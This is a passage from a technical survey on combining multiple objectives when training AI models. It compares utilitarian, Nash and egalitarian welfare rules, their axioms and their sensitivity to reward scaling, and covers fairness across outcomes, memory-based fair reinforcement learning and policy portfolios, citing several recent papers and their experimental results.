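| Rule | Value vector | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (10, 2) | 6 | 4.47 | 2 |
| Nash | (6.33, 4.75) | 5.54 | 5.48 | 4.75 |
| Egalitarian | (5.2, 5.2) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

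All three choices are Pareto optimal. Compared with the utilitarian choice, the Nash choice lowers the average by less than half a point and more than doubles the lowest value. Compared with the Nash choice, the egalitarian choice lowers the average by a further 0.34 and raises the lowest value by 0.45.

### The axioms behind the family

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that a few conditions lead to the power means. The first five conditions and the last are standard in welfare economics.

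1. Monotonicity: raising one objective without lowering another raises welfare. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) connects this to Derek Parfit's objection to "levelling down", which means making the better off worse off when nobody gains.
2. Symmetry: swapping the values of two objectives leaves welfare unchanged, so (10, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 10). Between people this is impartiality. Between helpfulness and harmlessness it is a claim that a point on either is worth the same.
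3. Continuity: a small enough change in the values can't reverse a strict ranking. No objective gets absolute priority over another.
4. Independence of unconcerned agents: an objective on which two policies have the same value doesn't affect which of them is better. If two assistants are equally funny, it doesn't matter how funny they are.
5. Independence of common scale: multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.
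6. Multiplicative linearity: doubling every value doubles welfare.
7. Unit scale: if every value is 1, welfare is 1.
8. The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving some value from a higher objective to a lower one, with the same total and a smaller gap, doesn't reduce welfare.

The first four conditions mean that welfare ranks policies by a sum f(v₁) + … + f(vₙ), with the same function f for every objective. The fifth then requires f to be a power or a logarithm, and the Pigou–Dalton principle limits the exponent to 1 or less. The sixth and seventh don't affect the ranking, but they put welfare in the same units as the values, so a developer can say that one group is below the overall level of welfare.

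The derivation needs at least three objectives. With only two, condition 4 follows from monotonicity, and other functions meet all the conditions, including a generalized Gini function that counts the lower value twice, adds the higher value and divides the total by 3. Condition 5 also assumes that zero is a meaningful point on the scale, since multiplying by 2 changes every value except zero. If we instead required the ranking to stay the same when the same constant is added to every value, f would have to be linear or exponential, which would exclude the Nash rule.

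Cousins also allows groups to be weighted, for example in proportion to their size. Symmetry then applies only if we swap the groups' weights along with their values.

### Leximin

The egalitarian minimum is a limit of the family, but it violates monotonicity and the independence of unconcerned agents. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, illustrates the second violation with (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5), which have the same minimum. If the first value rises to 11 in both, the minimums become 7 and 3.

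Maximising the minimum guarantees weak Pareto optimality, because a policy that was better on every objective would also have a higher minimum, but it does not guarantee full Pareto optimality. Suppose we add a third party that gets a value of 4 from every response. B is now (6, 5, 4) and D is (5, 4.5, 4). Both have a minimum of 4, so the rule ranks them equally even though B dominates D. The same problem can arise whenever the lowest value belongs to a party that no policy can help.

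Leximin breaks the tie in favour of B, whose second-lowest value is 5, compared with 4.5 for D. If mixtures are allowed, it selects (5.2, 5.2, 4), the same compromise between the first two parties as before. Leximin never selects a dominated policy, because the dominating policy's sorted values are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one.

Leximin is not continuous, since it ranks (5, 9) above (5, 6) but (4.999, 9) below it. Endriss notes that no function from value vectors to single numbers can represent leximin. With two objectives, such a function would need a gap between its values at (x, x) and (x, x + 1) for every real number x, and these gaps could never overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions. Training algorithms that need a single number to maximise can therefore only approximate leximin, for instance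 by using a power mean with a very negative exponent.

Leximin also satisfies Hammond equity, a strong condition that *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) discusses alongside the Pigou–Dalton principle. Both favour narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person. Pigou–Dalton applies only when the total stays the same, while Hammond equity applies however much the better-off person loses, as long as that person remains better off. Hammond equity therefore ranks (4.1, 5) at least as high as (4, 20), whereas the Nash rule prefers (4, 20).

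### What each rule has to compare

Rescaling an objective can change the utilitarian and egalitarian choices, but not the Nash choice. Suppose we triple every harmlessness score, which turns A into (10, 6), B into (6, 15) and C into (2, 18). The utilitarian choice moves from A to B, because B's total is now 21 and A's is 16. The egalitarian choice becomes a 9 to 4 mixture of A and B, which scores about 8.77 on both objectives. In the original units that is (8.77, 2.92), much closer to A than the earlier egalitarian choice. The Nash choice is still 1/12 A and 11/12 B, because tripling one factor triples every product.

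If we instead add 10 to every harmlessness score, the utilitarian choice stays at A, because every policy's total rises by 10. The Nash choice moves to A, whose product is now 120, compared with 90 for B. The egalitarian choice also moves to A, because helpfulness is now the lower score for every policy and A has the highest helpfulness score.

| Change to the values | Utilitarian ranking | Nash ranking | Egalitarian ranking |
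|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one objective by a positive number | Can change | Stays the same | Can change |
| Add a constant to one objective | Stays the same | Can change | Can change |
| Add the same constant to every objective | Stays the same | Can change | Stays the same |
| Apply the same increasing function to every value | Can change | Can change | Stays the same |

Endriss, drawing on Hervé Moulin's work, reports two results about rules that satisfy symmetry, unanimity, independence of unconcerned agents and the Pigou–Dalton principle. Among these rules, only the utilitarian sum is unaffected by adding a separate constant to each objective, and only the Nash product is unaffected by multiplying each objective by a separate positive number. Both results require some mild technical assumptions.

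The utilitarian rule requires a common unit, so that we can compare a gain on one objective with a loss on another. The egalitarian rule requires us to be able to tell which of two objectives has the higher level. The Nash rule requires neither comparison, only a meaningful zero for each objective.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a heart allocation system on six objectives. They rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1, estimated weights for each participant that added up to 1, and averaged the weights. Life years gained per donor received 0.37 and transport distance only 0.04. Averaging the weights amounts to adding up the participants' utilities. Those utilities share a common unit because everyone's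 weights have the same total, a choice that is easy to overlook. Stretching the range of one objective would not change any participant's own ranking, but it would reduce the influence of those who care most about that objective.

In simulation, the optimised policy scored 0.441 on the averaged utility, compared with 0.308 for the current US policy. It did better on five of the six objectives, but donor hearts travelled an average of 731 miles instead of 610. The optimised policy therefore doesn't dominate the current one, and the claim that it is better depends on the weights.

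### Choosing a zero for learned rewards

Rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, so no amount of comparison data can determine whether the Nash choice should be A or a mixture that is mostly B. The developer has to choose the zero point, which is a normative decision.

Adding the same constant k to both objectives also changes the Nash choice. For k between −2 and 22, the Nash choice gives A with probability (2 + k)/24, which is half the time at k = 10. From k = 22 it always gives A. A large enough constant makes the Nash rule agree with the utilitarian one, because the percentage differences between the values become small.

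One way to set the zero point is to measure gains over a benchmark. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) does this for systems with costs, basing Nash welfare on each party's savings relative to a benchmark cost. For a language model, the obvious benchmark is the reference model. If the reference model gives the four responses equal probability, its value vector is (5.75, 4.375), and the Nash choice is about (6.29, 4.78), almost the same as before. If it always gives D, the Nash choice is B. If it always gives C, which is Pareto optimal, no policy improves on it for both objectives, so the Nash rule has no pair of positive gains to multiply.

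The reference model is a reasonable benchmark when users would otherwise have had it. This choice is harder to defend if the model already serves one group badly, because the Nash rule then measures that group's gains from a low starting point.

### Arrow, Sen and Roberts on comparing utilities

Economists reached the question of comparability through an impossibility theorem. It concerns Arrow's rules for turning individual rankings into a social ranking. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, states Arrow's four conditions:

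- The rule produces a complete and consistent social ranking for every possible collection of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, society does too.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If one party ranks x above y above z, a second ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, every rule fails at least one of the conditions.

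In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework to rules that use utility numbers instead of rankings, and specified which features of those numbers are meaningful. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer utility information the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if differences between a party's utilities are meaningful, as long as we can choose the zero and unit separately for each party. The third condition allows a rule to look at only two options at a time, and a party's utilities for two options, measured on an arbitrary scale, show only which one it prefers.

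Comparisons between parties help, but Roberts explains that each kind permits only a few rules. If only gains and losses are comparable, the rule must be a weighted sum, and treating people alike makes the weights equal. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved this in 1977. If only levels are comparable, a rule that treats people alike must judge each option by the person at one fixed rank, such as the worst-off or the middle person. If worse-off people must also count for at least as much as better-off people, the only remaining rule is to judge each option by its worst-off person.

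Making both levels and differences comparable still excludes the Nash rule and most other power means. Roberts gives the example of a society that considers (10, 10) exactly as good as (8, 14). If the zero point and the common unit are arbitrary, it must also consider (10, 10) as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). The better-off person has to gain twice what the other loses, however unequal the result. Under the Nash rule, (10, 10) is as good as (8, 12.5) and (5, 20), so the required gain per point lost rises from 1.25 to 2. An aversion to inequality that grows like this needs a fixed reference point, such as a level of utility that counts as zero for everyone. With a common unit and such a zero, all the power means can be used.

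Even the utilitarian rule requires more than a ranking of gains and losses by size. If one party gains more from a change than either of two others loses, the total may still rise or fall, depending on the amounts. Roberts proves that a rule limited to the order of gains and losses between the two options must add up the utilities of just two people and ignore everyone else. In practice, other options can serve as a reference for measuring the amounts. This departs slightly from Arrow's third condition, and Roberts thinks few people have noticed that the usual approach relies on this departure.

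Sen also considered partial comparability. We may be unable to measure exactly how much Nero gained from the burning of Rome, but we can be confident that the other Romans together lost more. In the running example, suppose we know only that a point for the second party is worth between half a point and two points for the first. B then has a higher total than C or (5.2, 5.2) at every exchange rate in this range, even though it dominates neither. We still can't rank A and B, because their order switches at an exchange rate of 4/3. This is probably the most realistic position for a developer with separately trained reward models, who can rule out absurd exchange rates but can't defend a precise one.

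### Arguments for and against each rule

Besides his theorem about social rankings, Harsanyi had a simpler argument for the utilitarian rule. Imagine choosing a policy without knowing which party you will be, with an equal chance of being either. Someone who maximises expected utility would choose A, because its average of 6 is the highest. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that people who have no basis for assigning probabilities, and whose whole lives are at stake, should protect themselves against the worst position. (His own principle concerned income, opportunities and similar goods rather than utility.)

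Rawls's argument is strongest when the stakes are high and nobody can opt out. It is stronger for an assistant that decides benefit claims than for one that suggests recipes, since a user who dislikes the recipes can look elsewhere.

The main objection to the utilitarian rule is that it ignores who gets what. Endriss points out that it ranks (101, 0) above (50, 50). Rawls traced this to treating separate people as one person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. The objection has little force when the objectives are qualities rather than people's welfare, since a low score is then not any person's loss.

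The egalitarian rule has the opposite problem, because it lets a tiny gain for the worst-off party outweigh large losses for everyone else. If one party is at 4 and 999 others are at 9, the rule would accept a fall from 9 to 5 for all 999 to raise the first party to 4.01. The subtitle of *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) refers to the two problems as the "tyrannies of aggregation and non-aggregation".

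An intermediate exponent makes it harder for many small gains to outweigh one large loss, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose one party falls from 9 to 1 while many others rise from 9 to 9.01. This change counts as an improvement under the utilitarian rule once there are more than 800 gainers. The Nash rule requires about 1,980, and an exponent of −1 requires about 7,200. With enough gainers, the change is an improvement under any finite exponent. Choosing an exponent therefore means deciding how many small gains can justify one large loss, and the axioms don't determine that number.

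The Nash rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. He showed that a few conditions on a fair agreement, including Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of each party's units, lead to maximising the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. At the Nash solution, (6.33, 4.75), a small move towards A would raise the first party's value by the same percentage as it lowered the second's. This compromise is attractive to parties who accept proportional gains as a common standard.

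Nash bargaining gives more to parties who need an agreement less. In the example, raising the first party's fallback from 0 to 2 moves the Nash choice from (6.33, 4.75) to (7.33, 4). The first party gets more only because it would lose less if the agreement failed. This may sensibly predict how negotiators behave, but it is a questionable principle for a public service, where people with poor alternatives often have the strongest claims.

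The Nash rule is also sensitive to small errors in utilities near zero. The geometric mean is 0.1 for (0.0001, 100) and 1 for (0.01, 100), so an error of about 0.01 changes welfare tenfold. Cousins argues that this instability makes it impossible to guarantee in general how much data is enough to estimate welfare accurately. For objectives that are losses, he proposes minimising power means with exponents of at least 1, which don't have this problem.

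### Small portfolios for every exponent

If people can't agree on an exponent, a developer can offer them several policies. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for every exponent p from minus infinity to 1. A policy is nearly optimal for a given p if it achieves at least a fraction c of the highest possible welfare for that p. The developer chooses c, such as 0.9.

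Their algorithm works upwards from the egalitarian end:

1. Find the best policy for the exponent p₀ = −ln n / ln(1/c), where n is the number of parties. With four parties and c = 0.9, p₀ is about −13. At this exponent the power mean is at most 1/c times the minimum, so the policy is good enough for every lower exponent too.
2. Search for a higher exponent up to which this policy still achieves c times the best welfare. The search repeatedly halves the interval of candidates. It only has to check the ends of an interval, because welfare never falls as the exponent rises.
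3. Find the best policy for the new exponent, add it to the portfolio, and repeat until the exponent reaches 1.

The portfolio stays small because the best attainable welfare grows by a factor of at least 1/√c from each chosen exponent to the next, except possibly at the last step. It can't grow by more than a factor of κ in total, where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. The number of policies is therefore at most about 2 ln κ / ln(1/c), plus a small constant, regardless of the number of parties. With κ = 10 and c = 0.9, this is about 44.

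In the running example, policy B alone is enough for c = 0.9. It achieves 92% of the best average, 99.9% of the best geometric mean and 96% of the best minimum, and stays above 90% at every exponent in between.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in three settings. In the first, a simulated taxi serves four routes on a six-by-six grid and may neglect the harder ones. In the second, an agency responding to a simulated natural disaster divides aid among twelve clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. The third uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers in automated calls. Health workers can personally phone only a few mothers each week. The parties in this setting are groups of mothers with different social backgrounds.

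The results give the lowest fraction of the best welfare that each portfolio achieved across a grid of exponents. The two comparison methods build a portfolio of the same size, either from the best policies for random exponents or from random policies:

| Setting | Policies in portfolio | Algorithm | Random exponents | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
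| Disaster aid | 3 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.591 |
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.627 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Two to five policies cover most of the range in the disaster and health settings. Random exponents do nearly as well there once the portfolio has two policies, so the algorithm's advantage is modest. The advantage is much larger in the taxi setting, but those results are erratic. The portfolio of eight reached only 0.87 instead of the intended 0.9, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. The taxi also receives rewards of 0 and −10, although the theory assumes all rewards are positive.

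The algorithm has to find the best policy for many exponents that it doesn't end up using. It solved for a best policy 62 times to build the five-policy disaster portfolio and 144 times to build the ten-policy taxi portfolio. Another version needs less computation because it solves only one problem for each policy in the portfolio. It starts with p₀ and 1, then repeatedly splits the interval that its policies seem to cover worst. Its largest portfolios reached 0.921 for disaster aid, 0.990 for health calls and 0.92 for the taxi.

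In all three tests, the algorithm chose from a fixed collection of policies Kim and colleagues had already trained. A score of 1.000 means the portfolio matched the best policy in that collection at every exponent they checked, but a better policy might exist outside it. With a fixed collection, a developer could instead evaluate every policy once. The savings would matter more if each search required training a new model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with portfolios that cover every set of weights in a weighted sum instead of every exponent.

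The guarantee also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. In the running example, A achieves only 38% of the best minimum. If we add 100 to every reward, A becomes (110, 102) and achieves at least 96% of the best welfare at every exponent, so A alone would be an acceptable portfolio for c = 0.9, even though the second party is no better off.

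## Should welfare be judged on each outcome or on averages?

The previous section applied the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules to a policy's average values. These averages can hide inequality. A policy that favours one party half the time and the other party the other half gives both the same average, although it never treats them equally. A developer who objects to this can apply the welfare function to each outcome and then average the results.

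### Two formulas

Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the rewards that the n objectives receive in one outcome. An outcome can be a single response or everything that happens in a longer task. The rewards are random if the policy or its environment is random, and E stands for the expected value. A welfare function W then gives a policy two possible scores:

- The welfare of averages is W(E[G₁], …, E[Gₙ]). Reinforcement learning researchers call it the scalarized expected return (SER).
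- The average welfare is E[W(G₁, …, Gₙ)]. They call it the expected scalarized return (ESR).

The scores are equal if W is a weighted sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. They can differ for every power mean with an exponent p below 1. Suppose a policy produces (9, 1) and (1, 9) with equal probability. Its averages are (5, 5), so the welfare of averages is 5 for any p. But each outcome has a geometric mean of 3 and a minimum of 1, so the average welfare is 3 under the Nash rule and 1 under the egalitarian rule. Any two unequal values would work in place of 9 and 1, because a power mean with p below 1 is lower than the ordinary average unless the values are equal.

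For concave welfare functions, the average welfare across outcomes is never higher than the welfare of the average outcome. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) derive this from Jensen's inequality in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

### A coin toss between unequal outcomes

Suppose that a model has three possible responses, X, Y and Z, which give two parties rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The egalitarian rule scores three of its policies as follows:

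| Policy | Average values | Minimum of the averages | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always Z | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| A fair coin toss between X and Y | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Always giving Z has the highest average minimum, because X and Y each leave one party with nothing. But tossing a coin between X and Y gives each party an average of 5, which dominates Z. Judging fairness outcome by outcome can therefore lead to choosing a policy that is Pareto dominated in expectation.

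The Nash rule leads to the same conflict, since X and Y each have a product of 0. Power means with an exponent below about 0.76 also lead to it. Above 0.76, X and Y each have a higher power mean than Z, so average welfare no longer favours Z. The welfare of averages favours the coin toss for every exponent below 1.

If the rewards are the parties' utilities, both parties prefer the coin toss. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a non-linear rule can't both rank lotteries by expected utility and always respect unanimous preferences. Calculating the welfare of each outcome and then averaging ranks lotteries by expected utility, but it can overrule a preference both parties share. Calculating welfare from each party's average reward respects their shared preference but violates the independence axiom.

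### Fairness before and after the coin falls

Economists call the two approaches "ex ante" and "ex post", meaning before and after chance has settled the outcome. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's theorem on ex ante grounds. In the example, a utilitarian is indifferent between always giving X and tossing a coin between X and Y, because the total is 10 either way. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second party a fair chance.

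The welfare of averages is consistent with Diamond's view because the minimum rises from 0 to 5, but average welfare is not, because one party gets nothing in either case. His objection therefore applies to measures of fairness in each outcome as well as to the utilitarian sum.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the rules of rational choice under risk apply to social decisions too. His side can argue that a developer who recalculated after every toss would never accept a result. If the coin selects X, the second party is certain to get 0, and another toss would raise the minimum of the averages back to 5. Defenders of the coin toss can answer that the second party has already had its chance, but then the developer has to commit in advance to accepting the first result.

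The philosopher John Broome argued that when two people have equal claims to something indivisible, a lottery partly satisfies both claims. He also treated unfairness as part of the outcome. Giving the item to one person after a fair coin toss is then a better outcome than giving it to the same person without one, so preferring the toss need not violate the independence axiom. This is hard to apply to a language model, because a reward model normally scores the text of a response without information about how the policy chose it.

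The economist Marc Fleurbaey has defended the ex post side. He argues that both parties prefer the coin toss only because neither knows who will lose, whereas the person choosing the policy already knows that somebody will end up with 0. In 2010 Fleurbaey proposed finding, for each outcome, the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averaging those levels. A power mean gives this level. Under the Nash rule, for example, (9, 1) is as good as (3, 3), so the level is 3. For power means, Fleurbaey's proposal is therefore the same as average welfare.

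The ex post view also ranks the earlier gamble between (10, 10) and (0, 0) above the toss between X and Y, although both average (5, 5). The gamble's average minimum is 5 instead of 0, because the two parties always receive equal amounts. A developer who finds both Diamond's judgement and this one convincing could average the ex ante and ex post scores. Always giving X would then score 0, the toss between X and Y 2.5, and the shared gamble 5. But Z would score 4, so this compromise still ranks Z above the toss between X and Y, which both parties prefer.

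### Responses, prompts and repeated use

A language model's averages cover both its random responses and the prompts it receives, so there are at least three places to apply the welfare function. A developer can apply it to each response, to the average rewards for each prompt, or to the average over all prompts. With the egalitarian minimum, the choice changes the ranking of these policies:

| Policy | Each response | Each prompt | All prompts |
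|---|---|---|---|
| Always Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A coin toss between X and Y on every prompt | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| X on half of the prompts and Y on the rest | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The third policy doesn't use randomness, but it raises the same question because it benefits one party on some prompts and the other party on different prompts.

Whether to judge welfare on each outcome or on averages depends on whether a gain in one outcome can make up for a loss in another. It often can't when the objectives are qualities of a response. Refusing a harmless question doesn't make up for giving out instructions for a poison, even if the averages look balanced. In such cases, it is better to apply the welfare function to each response.

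Averages make more sense when the same people use a model repeatedly. Kim and colleagues recommend calculating welfare for each outcome and then averaging it when a single run matters most, and averaging the rewards before calculating welfare when the policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate. Averages are harder to justify when a group uses the model repeatedly but each member asks only one question. The group's average can be high even though some members got nothing, and other members' good answers don't compensate them.

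The two scores also differ less when an outcome covers more prompts. Suppose the same two parties share a series of prompts and the model tosses a coin for each one. The lower of their two totals, divided by the number of prompts, averages 0 for one prompt, 2.5 for two, about 3.8 for ten and about 4.6 for a hundred. From 16 prompts on, this average is higher than the 4 that Z guarantees.

Taking turns does best of the three policies on both scores. A model that gives X and then Y leaves each party with 10 after two prompts, compared with 8 from giving Z twice. However, the model needs a record of whose turn it is.

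The average welfare of single responses is easier to train on, because the developer can combine each response's rewards into one number and use it as an ordinary reward. Suppose the reference model gives X, Y and Z equal probability and the KL penalty has strength β = 1. If each response is rewarded by its minimum, the trained model gives Z about 96% of the time. If training instead maximises the minimum of the averages under the same penalty, the model gives Z only about 16% of the time. The second goal can't be scored one response at a time, because a response's value depends on the model's other responses. Xiong and Singh's projection optimization uses both single responses and averages.

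### Why a fair policy may need memory

In longer tasks, average welfare becomes the harder goal because past rewards can affect which action is best now, unless the welfare function is a weighted sum, where they only add a fixed amount to the final score. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which a policy maximises the product of two rewards and must choose between future rewards of (1, 1) and (10, 0). The first option looks better on its own, with a product of 1 compared with 0. But if the policy has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second option is better, with a product of 100 compared with 11.

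Fan and colleagues show how much a policy can lose without memory. Their example has n users and two rounds of rewards:

1. The environment picks one user at random and gives that user a reward of 1.
2. The policy picks one user to leave out and gives everyone else a reward of 1.

In the second round, a policy with memory leaves out the user who already has a reward. Everyone finishes with 1, so the Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean, is 1. A policy without memory cannot base its choice on who received the first reward, so it leaves out that user with probability 1/n. If it leaves out anyone else, that person finishes with 0, which makes the Nash welfare 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users.

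The loss disappears if we judge the policy on averages. A policy that leaves out a user at random gives each user an expected reward of 1/n in the first round and 1 − 1/n in the second. Each user's expected total is 1, so the welfare of averages is 1 even without memory. This fits the earlier result that random policies without memory can reach every attainable value vector.

Peng and colleagues also describe a taxi with enough time for three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each, so the possible outcomes are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The Nash rule selects (1, 1) when applied to each outcome, and the taxi then has to remember that it has already served A. As with Z, this choice is dominated in expectation, because choosing (3, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2) with probability 0.6 averages (1.2, 1.2).

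### Adding past rewards to the situation

A policy doesn't need to remember everything that has happened. Peng and colleagues prove that the current situation, the total reward so far on each objective, and the number of steps left are enough. Without discounting, the best attainable average welfare then satisfies

V(s, R, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)], with V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

Here, s is the current situation, R is the list of totals, t is the number of steps left, a is an action, r(s, a) is the list of rewards for taking a in s, and s′ is the next situation. A computer can solve this by working backwards from the last step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

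The same idea turns average welfare into an ordinary reward. At each step, the policy receives the change in welfare, W(R + r) − W(R). Over the whole task, these changes add up to the final welfare minus a constant, because the intermediate terms cancel. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction to train policies with standard algorithms.

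The difficulty is the number of possible totals, so Peng and colleagues' algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), rounds each total down to a point on a grid. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and a grid width of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two objectives and about 10 billion for five. Peng and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid brings the result as close to the best average welfare as the developer wants, if small changes in the totals cause only small changes in welfare.

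Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Fan and colleagues show that a policy with high expected Nash welfare could solve the problem of dividing indivisible items among people. Each step presents one item, and the policy chooses who gets it. For that problem, even getting within a certain constant factor of the best Nash welfare is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They note that an efficient method does exist for the Nash welfare of averages.

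Fan and colleagues propose Welfare Q-learning, a method that needs less computation. It keeps a table of estimated future rewards on each objective and picks the action with the highest welfare after adding the rewards earned so far. Their proof that the table converges is flawed because it requires a small change in the table to have only a small effect on the next update. Two actions can have almost equal welfare but very different rewards. For example, (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) have the same product, so a tiny change can switch the update from one to the other. Even if the table converges, Fan and colleagues don't claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

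Peng and colleagues compared RAVI with several methods in a simulated taxi service, where each objective is a queue of passengers. One alternative divides the time equally among policies that each serve a single queue. Another maximises an equally weighted sum. These are the average welfare scores for two and five queues:

| Queues | Welfare function | RAVI | Equal time per queue | Welfare Q-learning | Weighted sum |
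|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nash | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0 |
| 2 | Minimum | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 5 | Nash | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 5 | Minimum | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAVI did best in most settings, and its advantage was clearest with five queues. With two queues, it lost to the simple equal-time method on the minimum, which an exact algorithm could not do. Peng and colleagues used a coarser grid than their guarantee requires, which may explain the loss. The simulated taxi environment also has no randomness, so the results are better evidence for the value of memory than for protection against bad luck.

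### Adding fairness after training

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, apply the running totals to a policy that somebody has already trained to maximise a plain sum. They leave that policy unchanged and train a small separate network, QFair, on records of its behaviour with some random actions mixed in. QFair takes the situation and the totals so far and estimates how much each action would add to final welfare. The adjusted policy gives an action a probability proportional to

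π(a | s) × exp(Q(s, R, a) / β)

where π is the original policy, Q is QFair's estimate and β controls how closely the adjusted policy follows the original. This is the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. The method needs the separate rewards to be visible while the policy is running.

Siddique and colleagues used generalized Gini welfare, which gives lower values more weight. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies had more balanced populations than both the original policies and policies trained directly for fairness. A second simulation, in which an agent harvests four crops, was less encouraging. These are the results for policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

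| Policy | Total reward | Lowest crop reward | Highest crop reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Adjusted with QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained directly for fairness | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjusted policy earned more in total but still almost ignored one crop. QFair estimates outcomes as if the original policy resumed after the next action, so it probably undervalues a long walk to a neglected crop.

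Siddique and colleagues also mix up the two scores. They say that fairness requires the welfare of averages, and they evaluate their policies that way in the otter simulation. But QFair's training target adds up changes in welfare, which gives average welfare, and their proof treats the two as equal. They differ in the X, Y, Z example. If the lower value has a weight of 2/3 and the higher value 1/3, Z has a welfare of 4, and X and Y each have about 3.33. Z therefore scores highest on the training target, while the coin toss scores highest on the stated goal, with 5.

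### Pareto optimality for whole distributions

If a developer judges each outcome, ordinary Pareto dominance can discard the best policy, as it does with policy Z. For this case, Cai and colleagues define a stricter kind of dominance. One policy stochastically dominates another if their outcomes have different probability distributions and the first has at least as high an expected utility for every non-decreasing utility function. "Non-decreasing" means that a higher reward on any objective never lowers utility. A policy is distributionally Pareto optimal if no available policy stochastically dominates it.

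The coin toss between X and Y doesn't stochastically dominate Z, because the minimum is a non-decreasing function and its average is 0 for the coin toss and 4 for Z. Cai and colleagues prove that a policy is distributionally Pareto optimal if it maximises the expected value of a strictly increasing utility function, or if it is the only policy that maximises the expected value of a non-decreasing one. Z meets the second condition because every other policy has a lower average minimum. They also prove that every ordinary Pareto-optimal policy is distributionally Pareto optimal.

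The new criterion therefore never rules out more policies than the old one, and it often rules out far fewer. For single responses, it excludes only policies that sometimes give a dominated response. No response in the X, Y, Z example dominates another, so every policy passes. In the running example, with A (10, 2), B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5), every policy that never gives D passes. This includes the even mixture of A and C, which B dominates on averages. The criterion is a safe first filter for a developer who judges each outcome, but it leaves even more policies for the welfare function to choose between than ordinary Pareto optimality does.

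Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, apply the idea to language models. They want one model to serve users with different non-linear preferences:

1. They generate a library of utility functions, using small neural networks that can't decrease when a reward rises. Training pushes the functions to differ from one another.
2. Every function scores the rewards of each response in a data set. The response gets the label of the function under which it ranks highest relative to the other responses.
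3. They add the label to the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the response. Later rounds add good responses that the model has written itself.
4. A user's stated preferences, or the user's scores for a few example responses, determine which label the model sees.

The resulting policies are provably distributionally Pareto optimal if the model already maximises expected utility for each label. Imitating labelled responses doesn't ensure this. Even a mediocre response gets a label, because one of the functions has to rank it higher than the others do.

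In a blind comparison, 12 people each judged five pairs of answers for humour and helpfulness. They preferred UC-MOA to Rewards-in-Context, which writes target scores into the prompt, in 46 of 60 votes. The preference is clear but covers only five prompts. Training UC-MOA for ten preferences on the assistant task took 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context and 726.5 for training a separate model on each weighted sum.

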